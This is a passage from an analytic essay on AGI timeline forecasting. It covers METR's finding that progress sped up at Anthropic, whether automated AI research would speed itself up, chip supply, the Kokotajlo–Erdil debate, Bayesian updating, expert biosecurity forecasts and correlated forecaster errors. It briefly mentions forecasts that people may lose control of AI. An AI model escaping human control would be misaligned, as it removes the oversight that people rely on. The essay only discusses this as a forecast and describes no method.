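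The report did help with one narrower dispute. In July, Wiblin had seen six months' worth of progress in three months on Anthropic's internal index when Mythos came out, followed by two months at the old rate. He thought the best explanation was that Mythos was just a much larger model, which gives a single jump. Zvi thinks that reading is valid if you have only public models to go on, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. The 95% confidence interval for the speed-up on the index is 1.5 to 2.8 times, which excludes a constant rate of progress. People can still disagree about why progress sped up and whether it will keep speeding up.

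### Whether automated research speeds itself up

Dwarkesh Patel, who used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, has joined those who expect an intelligence explosion soon. In November 2026, he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he expected superintelligence by 2030. He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In a later reply to critics, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that such systems would fit as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

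The main argument against this is that researchers need computing power, and AI can't produce chips by thinking. Wiblin reads Anthropic's documents as implying that computing power matters more to its research than the number of staff. The company's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without a radical change in the pace of progress. Problems also get harder. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code, yet these better tools had only kept progress roughly steady. Wiblin thinks replacing all of Anthropic's staff with AI might only double the pace of progress, or might raise it 10- or 20-fold.

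A simple model shows why forecasters who differ only slightly about this can end up with very different dates. Suppose AI's research ability takes six months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

$$6 \times \frac{1 - q^n}{1 - q} \text{ months}$$

The value of *q* depends on how quickly problems get harder compared with how quickly the researchers improve. If each doubling needs 1.6 times as much research effort as the last, but AI supplies twice as much, then *q* is 1.6/2 = 0.8. If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much, *q* is 2.5/2 = 1.25.

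The first two doublings take 10.8 months when *q* is 0.8 and 13.5 months when it is 1.25. With data as noisy as METR's, the two cases would be hard to tell apart. But after two years, AI has doubled seven times in the first case, a 128-fold improvement, and three times in the second, an 8-fold improvement. Zvi argues more generally that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

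Nobody has measured *q* when there is far more talent than computing power. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that progress depends on some combination of the two, and that we don't know whether it would stall or accelerate sharply under such an imbalance. Historical data can't settle this, because AI companies have never had millions of capable researchers competing for the same chips.

### From tidy tasks to messy ones

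AI is best at tasks whose answers a computer can check, because developers can let a model try many times and reward it when it succeeds. A manager deciding which product to sell may not find out for a year, if ever, whether the choice was right. Many people with long timelines think this difference in how easily work can be checked will keep AI out of most jobs for a long time.

The best argument on the other side is that methods developed for narrow tasks have often turned out to be general. Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked well for generating text and images. Developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other tasks. Amodei made a similar case in February 2026. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's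 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he already sees plenty of generalisation beyond checkable tasks and gives a 90% chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within ten years.

One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that the hard part is choosing what to measure. A model trained to get a high score may find ways to raise the score without getting better at what people care about. Patel replies that AI research has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also studied why models have got better at learning from text since 2019, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. The data improved mostly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more of it. They didn't need expertise in any other field, so he thinks AI could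 take over this work too.

This is a good answer to doubts about automating AI research, but a weaker one to doubts about everything else. A model can be excellent at predicting text and still order too many eggs for a café. Wiblin collected results from July 2026 or shortly before on tasks that look more like ordinary work:

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval (single, well-specified tasks from 44 professions) | Graders prefer the human's answer less than 5% of the time | About 60% of the time in September 2025 |
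| Vending-Bench 2 (a simulated vending business that starts with $500) | About $10,000 | About $1,000 a year earlier; over $60,000 for a good human, in the creators' view |
| AA-Briefcase (a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files) | The best model completes everything in about 3% of tasks | None given |
| A real café in Stockholm with an AI manager | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months | Most new cafés close within a few years |

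AI does worse as the work gets more realistic, but it is improving even on the messy tasks. The improvement on GDPval may be exaggerated, because humans graded the early answers and AI graded the later ones. On the vending test, some recent models have made less money because their developers trained them not to use ruthless business tactics.

None of these tests shows whether the gap between tidy and messy work is closing. Wiblin thinks this is one of the most important open questions in AGI forecasting, and says nobody has a scale that fits both kinds of work. For example, it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to get 20% better at running a café.

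### Reliability and learning on the job

Long jobs have many steps, and one bad mistake can ruin the result. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, its chance is 90%. An AI agent could therefore seem useless for years and then suddenly become useful, even if its error rate falls steadily.

Something like this seems to have happened in late 2025, when programmers began to trust coding agents with large projects. Many people had argued that agents would first need a major new ability, such as continual learning, which lets a system keep learning from experience while it works. As far as Wiblin could tell, there had been no progress on that. More data and computing power had made the models reliable enough by reducing their chance of error at each step.

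Sceptics can reply that coding was the easiest case. A new employee can learn from a mistake within days, while a model mostly relies on notes it can reread. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the reasons AGI could come later than expected, because notes may be a poor substitute for real learning. Patel has argued for much of the last year and a half that the lack of learning limits what AI can do at work, and he still thinks so. Amodei thinks this lack probably doesn't matter, because a model can learn a great deal from the material it is given.

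Patel could have been right about this and still hold his new forecast. If AI can automate AI research without continual learning, the automated researchers could then work out how to add it. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about how much data models need to learn something new. So how long people expect the other barriers to last depends largely on whether they think AI research can speed itself up. Two people who agree on exactly what AI can't do today could differ by a decade on when it will be able to do it.

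### Money and chips

AI companies have improved their models partly by spending more on computing power every year, and better models bring in more revenue to pay for more computing power. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in the part of 2026 he had data for. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing about tenfold a year now that it accounts for so much of the total.

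AI companies could run out of chips to buy even with unlimited money. Wiblin says the supply of computing power for AI has been tripling each year, while the number of machines that print chips grows by only about 20%. The companies have partly made up the difference by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones and games consoles. They can't do this indefinitely, because if AI used a quarter of the world's chip production, for example, taking all the rest would only quadruple its supply. Wiblin expects the shortage by 2030, and Astral Codex Ten expects it in about 2028.

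Training methods may also face a limit. *METR Time Horizons* argues that recent progress was unusually fast because companies were quickly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. That share can't grow forever, so the post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its median estimate was still only three years to AGI.

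METR's study supports the fast view here, at least for a while. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It also saw no significant bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms for the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this second conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed the details. People who expect a chip shortage in 2028 would also predict a year without bottlenecks.

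### Kokotajlo and Erdil

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November 2026, is a long conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. Patel had planned a debate, but the two agreed on more than he expected. They disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%.

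Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data, until ten years of progress might happen in six months. He said the evidence was too weak for high confidence, and gave the scenario a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

Kokotajlo thinks that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it may instead come in 2028 or 2029. Once it happens, he expects progress to speed up, probably by a lot. When Patel described him as expecting AI to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him and said that people will probably lose control of AI unless they slow AI companies down substantially.

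They may disagree about only one of these steps. Suppose both give a 75% chance, an invented number, of full automation by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's 50% then implies a 67% chance that an explosion follows in time, and Erdil's 20% implies 27%. If AI took over research in 2027, both would raise their forecasts but still disagree about how likely an explosion was to follow.

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge. Kokotajlo's 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so Erdil would reach Kokotajlo's current probability if he saw evidence four times as likely in a world with an explosion as in one without. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides' odds differed by a factor of about 200. Kokotajlo and Erdil also agreed that even the lower probability means the world needs a serious plan, and that the United States should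 stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. Their agreement on these points may matter more to someone choosing a policy than the gap between 20% and 50%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo are much closer than their dates alone suggest. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI research alone may be automated next year. If an intelligence explosion would soon lead to full automation, Erdil's numbers imply about a 10% chance of it per year until the end of 2028, then only about 4% per year until 2040. He seems to think either the feedback loop works soon, or progress depends on slower things such as chips and data.

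Erdil's views have also moved. His 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast opens with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". In his essay that year, he put the chance of a software-driven explosion within a decade at about 10%. He now thinks the chance is at least that high within the next three years. The definitions differ a little, but sceptics can change their minds when the evidence changes, even if debate alone rarely persuades them.

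### Seeing the same jump and staying apart

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows how two people can reason correctly from the same news and disagree more than before. Take two hypotheses, that AI will take over most AI research by the end of 2028 ("soon") or that it won't ("later"). After a big jump in a benchmark score, the odds should change like this:

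$$\frac{P(\text{soon} \mid \text{jump})}{P(\text{later} \mid \text{jump})} = \frac{P(\text{soon})}{P(\text{later})} \times \frac{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{soon})}{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{later})}$$

Mira and Tom are invented forecasters who both start at 20%. Mira thinks the benchmark is a good guide to real research work, so she would consider a jump unlikely unless automation was close. Tom thinks companies train their models for this kind of test, so he would expect a jump most of the time even if it wasn't.

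| | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a jump if "soon" is true | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a jump if "later" is true | 20% | 64% |
| Probability of "soon" before the result | 20% | 20% |
| After a jump | 50% | 24% |
| After a second, independent jump | 80% | 28% |
| If there had been no jump at all | 6% | 12% |

Mira's odds go from 1 to 4 to even, because she thinks a jump is four times as likely if "soon" is true as if it is false. Tom thinks it is only 0.80/0.64 = 1.25 times as likely, so he multiplies his odds by 1.25. They started with the same odds and now differ by 26 percentage points, although neither made a mistake or ignored the evidence. A second jump roughly doubles the gap.

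Mira reacts more strongly than Tom in both directions because she trusts the benchmark more, not because she is biased towards early dates. Without the jump, she would have dropped to 6%, and Tom would have been the more optimistic of the two about AI progress.

To bring Tom and Mira closer to agreement, someone would have to test whether jumps in the benchmark lead to similar gains in real research. If a study found that earlier jumps nearly always had, Tom might accept Mira's figure of 20% in place of his 64%, and on recalculating he would also reach 50%. If the study found no connection, Mira should move towards Tom. In this example, such a study would do more to settle the argument than another record score.

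### What the next two years could settle

By the end of 2028, we will know whether AI has exceeded every human expert. That won't be a fair test of Kokotajlo's forecast if companies or governments slow development down, because the forecast assumes they don't. The result will also be only weak evidence about which forecaster is more reliable. Erdil put the chance of an explosion at 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at 50% or more. If Kokotajlo's figure was just above 50%, an explosion would favour him by about 2.5 to 1, and no explosion would favour Erdil by about 1.6 to 1.

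Their predictions for 2027 can be checked sooner. By then, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. But someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 should expect all of that too, so seeing it happen would hardly help show which view is right. If it doesn't happen, both will have been too optimistic.

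Better tests would be ones where the two sides expect different results:

- If Anthropic gives METR the same access again in late 2027, METR could see whether the pace had doubled again or stayed at about twice the old rate. People who believe in a strong feedback loop should expect it to rise. The answer would be most useful if Anthropic removed less of the evidence.
- AI-run shops could start to make money. Wiblin says that would be a really big update for him, because it would suggest that AI can do whole jobs. If they still lose money in 2028 while scores on tidy tests keep rising, people who doubt that skill carries over will have a stronger case.
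- Chip supply should become clearer. If AI companies can't get enough chips in 2028 and progress continues at the same speed anyway, the argument that computing power is the main limit will look much weaker.

Other disagreements will probably outlast 2028. If AI hasn't automated AI research by then, nobody will have seen what happens when automated researchers greatly outnumber the chips available to them. A failure to automate research in two years would also be weak evidence about whether it will take five years or twenty. Data on how quickly employers adopt AI will come late if adoption takes ten years or more, as Alexander thinks possible.

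Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how future AI systems would treat people once they far exceed us in number and ability, and about how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Two more years of friendly behaviour from systems that people can still switch off would fit both views.

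## The claim that only a few hundred people understand AI

Kokotajlo and Erdil know each other's arguments well and still disagree, which leaves everyone else unsure whom to believe. Some writers say that hardly anyone else is in a position to judge. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this claim in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), where he wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, had "situational awareness", by which he meant that they realised how far AI would go by the end of the decade.

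He argued that these people had correctly predicted the advances of the previous few years because they trusted the trends in computing power and algorithms when others called them crazy. He thought readers should take them seriously when they predict AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence by 2030. He wrote that whether they are right "remains to be seen", and that they might end up as "an odd footnote in history".

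Other people use a similar number to make different claims. The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao, who thinks "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train the most advanced models. The article concludes that progress depends on rare human talent, which is why companies compete fiercely to hire it.

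In February 2026, Matt Shumer wrote in *Something big is happening in AI* that "a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies" are shaping the future. Shumer runs an AI startup and doesn't count himself among them. He concludes that office workers should start using AI seriously and build up savings, because their jobs are next. Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*. They accepted that AI can now do long, complex tasks very quickly, but called the rest irresponsible, including the idea that a few people in Silicon Valley direct what happens to everyone else.

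The few hundred people Shumer describes have influence, and those Rao describes can build models, but neither group is necessarily good at predicting when AGI will arrive. Shumer even thinks understanding is easy to acquire. He writes that a reader who spends an hour a day with the best tools for six months would understand what's coming better than 99% of the people around them.

### What "understand" could mean

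Aschenbrenner's claim could mean that few people have seen the companies' unpublished results, that few can interpret the public evidence correctly, or that few accept his conclusion. Someone could check the first two. But under the third meaning, a person has to expect AGI soon to count as understanding AI, so the claim gives us no reason to expect AGI soon.

Under that definition, everyone who understands AI expects AGI soon, whether or not it is coming. In terms of Bayes' rule, the evidence is equally likely either way:

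$$\frac{P(\text{all who understand agree} \mid \text{AGI is near})}{P(\text{all who understand agree} \mid \text{AGI is far off})} = \frac{1}{1}$$

If a few hundred people who agree on a claim would be just as easy to find whether it was true or false, their agreement shouldn't change anyone's odds that it's true. For example, in most years someone could find a few hundred investors who are convinced that the stock market is about to crash, and in most years they're wrong.

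Aschenbrenner's wording makes this mistake easy. Near the end of the essay he describes the few hundred as people who "realize what's about to hit us", which assumes that he is right about what's coming. Shumer's essay leaves even less room for disagreement. He writes that anyone who still thinks AI is hitting a wall hasn't used the current models, has an incentive to play them down, or is relying on experience from 2024. He leaves out people who have used the latest models, have nothing to gain and still disagree. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus at least raised objections that someone could check. He wrote that Shumer got facts about reliability wrong and gave no data for one of his main claims.

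Requiring agreement would also exclude many people who follow AI closely. Fortune (2025) reported in March that many AI researchers saw company leaders' claims about imminent AGI as marketing. The vast majority of forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* fall far short of those leaders' warnings about superintelligence. These people may be wrong, but we can't conclude that they don't understand AI just because they expect AGI later.

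Aschenbrenner does offer one criterion that doesn't depend on his conclusion, which is having predicted earlier advances. This would be good evidence if someone had listed the few hundred people and their forecasts in advance, including any whose trendlines failed. A group chosen afterwards for having been right will always have an excellent record.

### How long private results stay private

One way to see how much the AI companies' private knowledge matters is to look at how long it took to become public.

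GPT-4 is the clearest older case. Aschenbrenner notes, citing OpenAI's technical report, that it finished training in August 2022. The following January, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, because the previous model had just got a D. GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A. It had already existed for about five months when Caplan made the bet, so someone at OpenAI could have warned him.

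| What insiders could know | When they could know it | When outsiders could | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good GPT-4 was | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| How good OpenAI's o3 was | By December 2024 | First scores in December 2024, the model itself in April 2025 | Up to 4 months or more |
| Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 | About a month |
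| The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic | August to October 2026, or earlier | November 2026 | Weeks to a few months |

In these cases the gap ranged from a few weeks to about seven months. Companies have good reason to publish impressive results quickly, because customers and investors respond to them. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof before releasing the model that produced it.

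But the table can include only knowledge that became public, so it probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. METR's headline estimate came out within weeks, but the evidence that Anthropic removed from the report is still private. Training methods and failed experiments may stay private for years. Some of what insiders know was never secret, but nobody has written it down. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, partly because so many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices.

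Even so, access can't explain most of the disagreement about AGI. More than two years have passed since Aschenbrenner wrote, so outsiders have now seen most of the models and test results that he could have known about. If those results were the reason to expect AGI by about 2027, outsiders should have come to agree once they saw them. Many did move their dates earlier, but in spring 2026 LEAP's median expert still predicted 2050. Companies now have newer private results that might be more convincing, but a few months of results would have to include something very important to justify a difference of more than twenty years.

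Forecasters also don't need inside access to expect AGI early. Aschenbrenner wrote that his essay rested on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Kokotajlo and Lifland have predicted similar dates while working outside the AI companies.

### Experts misreading the evidence

If skill is what is scarce, capable people should often misjudge AI even when they can see the relevant results. Biology is a good test because many biologists have spent decades on the tasks in question.

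The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, then estimated it again assuming that language models had reached various levels of ability.

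One of these levels was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions, which its makers wrote with 57 virologists. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own areas, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and beat 94% of the virologists when both answered the same questions.

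Most of the forecasters didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but o3 did so in April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute says this happened "in the months after they were surveyed", so the forecasters couldn't have looked up the result. They were still wrong by at least five years about something that was only months away. They had probably also underestimated the models already available, since AI is unlikely to have gone from far below the top team's level to matching it in a few months.

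The mistake matters for policy. The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The experts did not know that AI was about to do so, and by their own reasoning a better-informed estimate would have been about five times as high. They also thought that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their safeguards and suppliers of made-to-order DNA had to screen customers.

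This supports the idea that skill is scarce, because people with doctorates in biology and people with good forecasting records both made the error. But it doesn't show that a few hundred people in San Francisco have the skill. The survey had no comparison group of AI company researchers, who might have done better or worse.

A later experiment gives a reason to doubt that they would always do better. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to also use language models, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed for the experiment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

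| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time most people overestimated AI. The percentages correspond to about five novices in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but its result is hard to reconcile with a rise from 12% to 27%. The virologists were furthest off, even though they knew the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But there were only 17 of them, so the difference between them and everyone else could be chance.

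The two biology results are consistent. The virology test measured whether a model could answer a specialist's question, and the trial measured whether someone who had never worked in a laboratory could use the answers to do the work. Someone who always expects more from AI than others do would have been right about the test and wrong about the trial. Interpreting the evidence well requires knowing which results carry over to the real world, and informed people disagree about this when they forecast AGI.

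AI researchers have misread their own field too. In August 2021, when the best models were getting about 5% of the MATH competition problems right, professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do by June 2022. The best models reached 50% by mid-2022, far above the forecasters' upper range. Aschenbrenner reports that the median machine-learning researcher had been even more pessimistic than the forecasters.

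His method for avoiding such mistakes is simple. Computing power for the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms added about another threefold. He multiplied the two, looked at how much models had improved after earlier increases of the same size, and assumed that the next increase would improve them as much again. He writes that situational awareness "isn't actually that hard" if you look at the trends. If so, the skill shouldn't be limited to a few hundred people for long. The hard step is deciding whether another jump in computing power will produce something that can replace an AI researcher, which you can't determine from a trendline.

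### How many people are informed

The size of the informed group depends almost entirely on the definition.

| Who counts | Rough number | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can train the most advanced models | About 200 | Rao, in The Blaze | One entrepreneur's impression |
| Research staff at frontier companies | Several thousand | Wiblin's account of Anthropic, whose research team alone is in the thousands | No audited headcount; many work on narrow problems and may not see the key results |
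| Authors at the main conferences | About 20,000 in one year | The researchers AI Impacts emailed, who had published in 2023 at six venues | Includes many specialists who don't study AI progress; misses company researchers who don't publish |
| People who publish models of AI timelines | Perhaps a few dozen | A rough count of the main published models' authors | Nobody keeps a list; leaves out people who build models privately |
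| LEAP's experts | 339 at the start | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | The organisers chose them, so this is the size of a sample |

Rao's is the only estimate close to Aschenbrenner's number, though LEAP's panel happens to be about that size. Training a model also takes different skills from forecasting. It requires knowing how to keep thousands of chips working together and how to spot a failing run early, but not how often past trends in technology have stalled.

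Combining requirements can produce a figure of a few hundred. If 6,000 people at AI companies see useful private results, and one in twenty of them has spent serious time on forecasting, then 300 people meet both requirements. Both inputs are invented, and doubling or halving either would give a figure that could still be described as "a few hundred". Aschenbrenner's number could be about right for some such group. But the people in that group may still disagree with each other, and thousands of others meet one of the two requirements.

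### Forecasting without a field

In his essay, Aschenbrenner treats the shortage of informed people as a reason to trust the few who exist. Three years earlier, in *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky drew a more cautious conclusion from a similar observation. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which had produced many of the reports he relied on. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and put the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

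He wrote that no field of experts studied this question. Answering it takes some knowledge of AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and no job or degree covers all of them. He didn't think AI researchers could fill the gap alone, because they know part of the answer but building AI is a different activity from forecasting it. He compared relying on them to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also wasn't sure the subject would suit a university department, because he saw it as more like predicting an election result than explaining how voters and governments behave.

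Karnofsky then described a sceptic who worries that the discussion is "small, homogeneous and insular", and that clever people may be telling themselves a story about their own importance. The sceptic wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus, as climate scientists have. Karnofsky agreed with the worry but gave three reasons not to wait:

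1. A consensus could come too late. He compared the situation to a slow version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which each extra year of preparation is valuable.
2. Taking the idea seriously is a good way to find out what's wrong with it. His colleagues had first tried asking AI researchers and economists about their arguments, but the arguments were too vague for anyone to refute. They then wrote detailed reports and paid outside experts to review them. If there were better critics who thought the whole subject too silly to discuss, making it better known might draw them in.
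3. Anyone who always waits for a consensus will never be early to an important problem. He would accept some risk of fooling himself in exchange for acting in time when it mattered most.

These are good arguments for preparing, but none of them makes an early date more likely. The first applies to any disaster with a reasonable chance of happening soon, and it supports cheap precautions much more strongly than expensive ones. The third would also apply to many other alarming ideas with few supporters. Karnofsky partly deals with this by asking people to investigate before they act, but most readers can't investigate very far, which is why they wanted a consensus.

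The second reason has held up best. The idea that AI could transform the world within decades is now famous and has attracted detailed criticism from people such as Erdil, who build their own models. The criticism has shown more precisely what people disagree about, such as whether automated research would speed itself up or run short of chips, but it hasn't refuted the idea.

Something like a field has also developed since 2021, including METR's measurements, the AI Futures Project's published models and several years of scored predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's recent LEAP surveys have covered robotics, economic effects, security and AI research, which span much of the knowledge that Karnofsky thought the subject needed.

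The sceptic in Karnofsky's essay would still be waiting for a consensus about dates, but opinion has moved towards Karnofsky's conclusion. In 2021, many people thought his estimate of a 10% chance by 2036 was bold. By 2026, LEAP's experts, who expect slower progress than most people at AI companies, in effect gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, under a demanding definition.

The field is also still small. One organization, the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the 2022 tournament, the adversarial collaboration, LEAP and both biosecurity surveys, so a flaw in its methods could affect much of the best evidence. When McLean asked 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 what mistakes their community had made, common answers included being too insular and not thinking independently enough. Yet he found more disagreement among them than he expected. Seven thought that the first human-level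 AI would broadly resemble today's language models, while four thought it would be quite different.

### How people join the informed few

People can join this small group by getting a job at an AI company, or by becoming known through essays, forecasts or friends. Aschenbrenner describes a "weirdly-small circle" who study the trends together on weekdays and see each other at weekends. He wrote that he probably knew, directly or through one other person, everyone who could plausibly run a government AGI project. The people he thanks for formative discussions include Karnofsky and Patel, whose views on timelines have reached large audiences.

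Most of these routes favour people who already expect AGI soon, and someone who joins and then decides that AGI is far off has less reason to stay. The effect on the group's opinions is

$$\text{odds inside} = \text{odds in the profession} \times \frac{\text{chance that an early believer joins}}{\text{chance that a late believer joins}}$$

where the odds are the number who expect AGI soon divided by the number who don't.

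Suppose half the researchers in a hypothetical profession of 10,000 expect AGI within ten years. If 8% of these believers and 2% of the doubters join the inner group, it will have 400 believers and 100 doubters. Then 80% of the inner group expect AGI within ten years, compared with 48% of the remaining researchers. A journalist comparing the two groups might conclude that the insiders know something the others don't, even though all the researchers have seen the same evidence.

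Two surveys from around the end of 2024 suggest that this kind of selection can have a large effect. The conference researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, while half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey expected it by 2030. Epoch AI describes AI Digest's respondents as fairly junior, so inside access can't explain most of the twelve-year difference. But they may have followed recent progress more closely than the average conference author, so some of the difference could reflect better information.

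Selection can lead other groups to forecast later dates. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions where expecting little change is often a good strategy. Researchers who have spent their careers on other methods have a reason to hope that large language models will stall. Well-known critics of AI hype have audiences who expect them to remain critical.

Insiders may still be right, since some people join AI companies because they noticed strong evidence before others did. A company's researchers would tend to expect AGI early whether they were drawn there by good judgement or by enthusiasm. The company could learn more by asking researchers when they expect AGI on their first day and again a year later. If their dates were early from the start and barely moved, unreleased models and internal results would have had little influence on their forecasts. If their dates varied widely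 at first and most moved earlier after they saw the private evidence, outsiders would have a much better reason to defer to them.

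## How much agreement within a small, connected group is worth

Suppose 300 people at AI companies all forecast AGI for about 2028. If each of them had worked alone from different evidence, their agreement would be strong evidence that the date was roughly right. But if they had all read the same charts and discussed them with the same friends, they could all be wrong for the same reason. In that case, an outsider who had seen ten of the forecasts would learn almost nothing from the other 290.

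### Averaging forecasts with related errors

We can treat each person's forecast as the true date plus an error. We assume for now that the errors average zero, so the group doesn't lean towards early or late dates. Each error has variance *s*², so *s* is the typical size of an error. The correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, which is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

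To find the variance of an average of *n* forecasts, add up the errors, square the total, take its expected value and divide by *n*². The square contains *n* terms for individual errors, worth *s*² each, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs of people, worth *rs*² each. The variance is therefore

$$\frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

If *r* is 0, this is *s*²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as more people join. For other values, it helps to write the same quantity as

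$$rs^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{n}$$

Adding people reduces the second term but not the first, which is the error they share.

The effective number of forecasters is the number of fully independent people whose average would be equally precise. Independent people would have a variance of *s*² divided by their number, so the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The equivalent number of independent forecasters never exceeds 1/*r*, however many people join. The idea goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. A later note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), addresses the same question.

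| Correlation between errors (*r*) | Ten people count as | 300 people count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 300 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from ten people to 300 adds the equivalent of little more than half an independent forecaster. If each person is typically wrong by ten years, the average of all 300 is typically wrong by five and a half years. If their errors were unrelated, the average would typically be wrong by about seven months.

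Adding another 300 insiders to the first 300 would cut the variance by only about 0.4%. Adding instead one outsider whose typical error is twice an insider's but unrelated to theirs would cut it by about 7%, if her forecast got the best weight, which is also about 7%. Even with one vote in 301, she would help slightly more than the 300 extra insiders. But her forecast is still much less accurate than the insiders' average, and giving it half the total weight would more than triple the variance.

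The 0.3 in this example is an assumption, and nobody has measured *r* for AGI forecasts. Measuring it would require the same people's errors on many resolved questions, and AGI is one question that hasn't resolved. Benchmark questions could supply an estimate, but the proportion of error that people share might be higher or lower for AGI than for next year's test scores.

We can't work out *r* from how much people disagree, either, because the variance between their forecasts is on average (1 − *r*)*s*², which leaves out the shared error. Suppose 300 forecast dates have a standard deviation of five years. That spread is consistent with unrelated errors, in which case each person is typically wrong by five years and the average by about three and a half months. It is also consistent with an *r* of 0.8, in which case each person is typically wrong by 11 years and the average by ten. A margin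 of error calculated from the spread of answers, as in a poll, therefore covers only the errors that people don't share.

### A bias common to everyone

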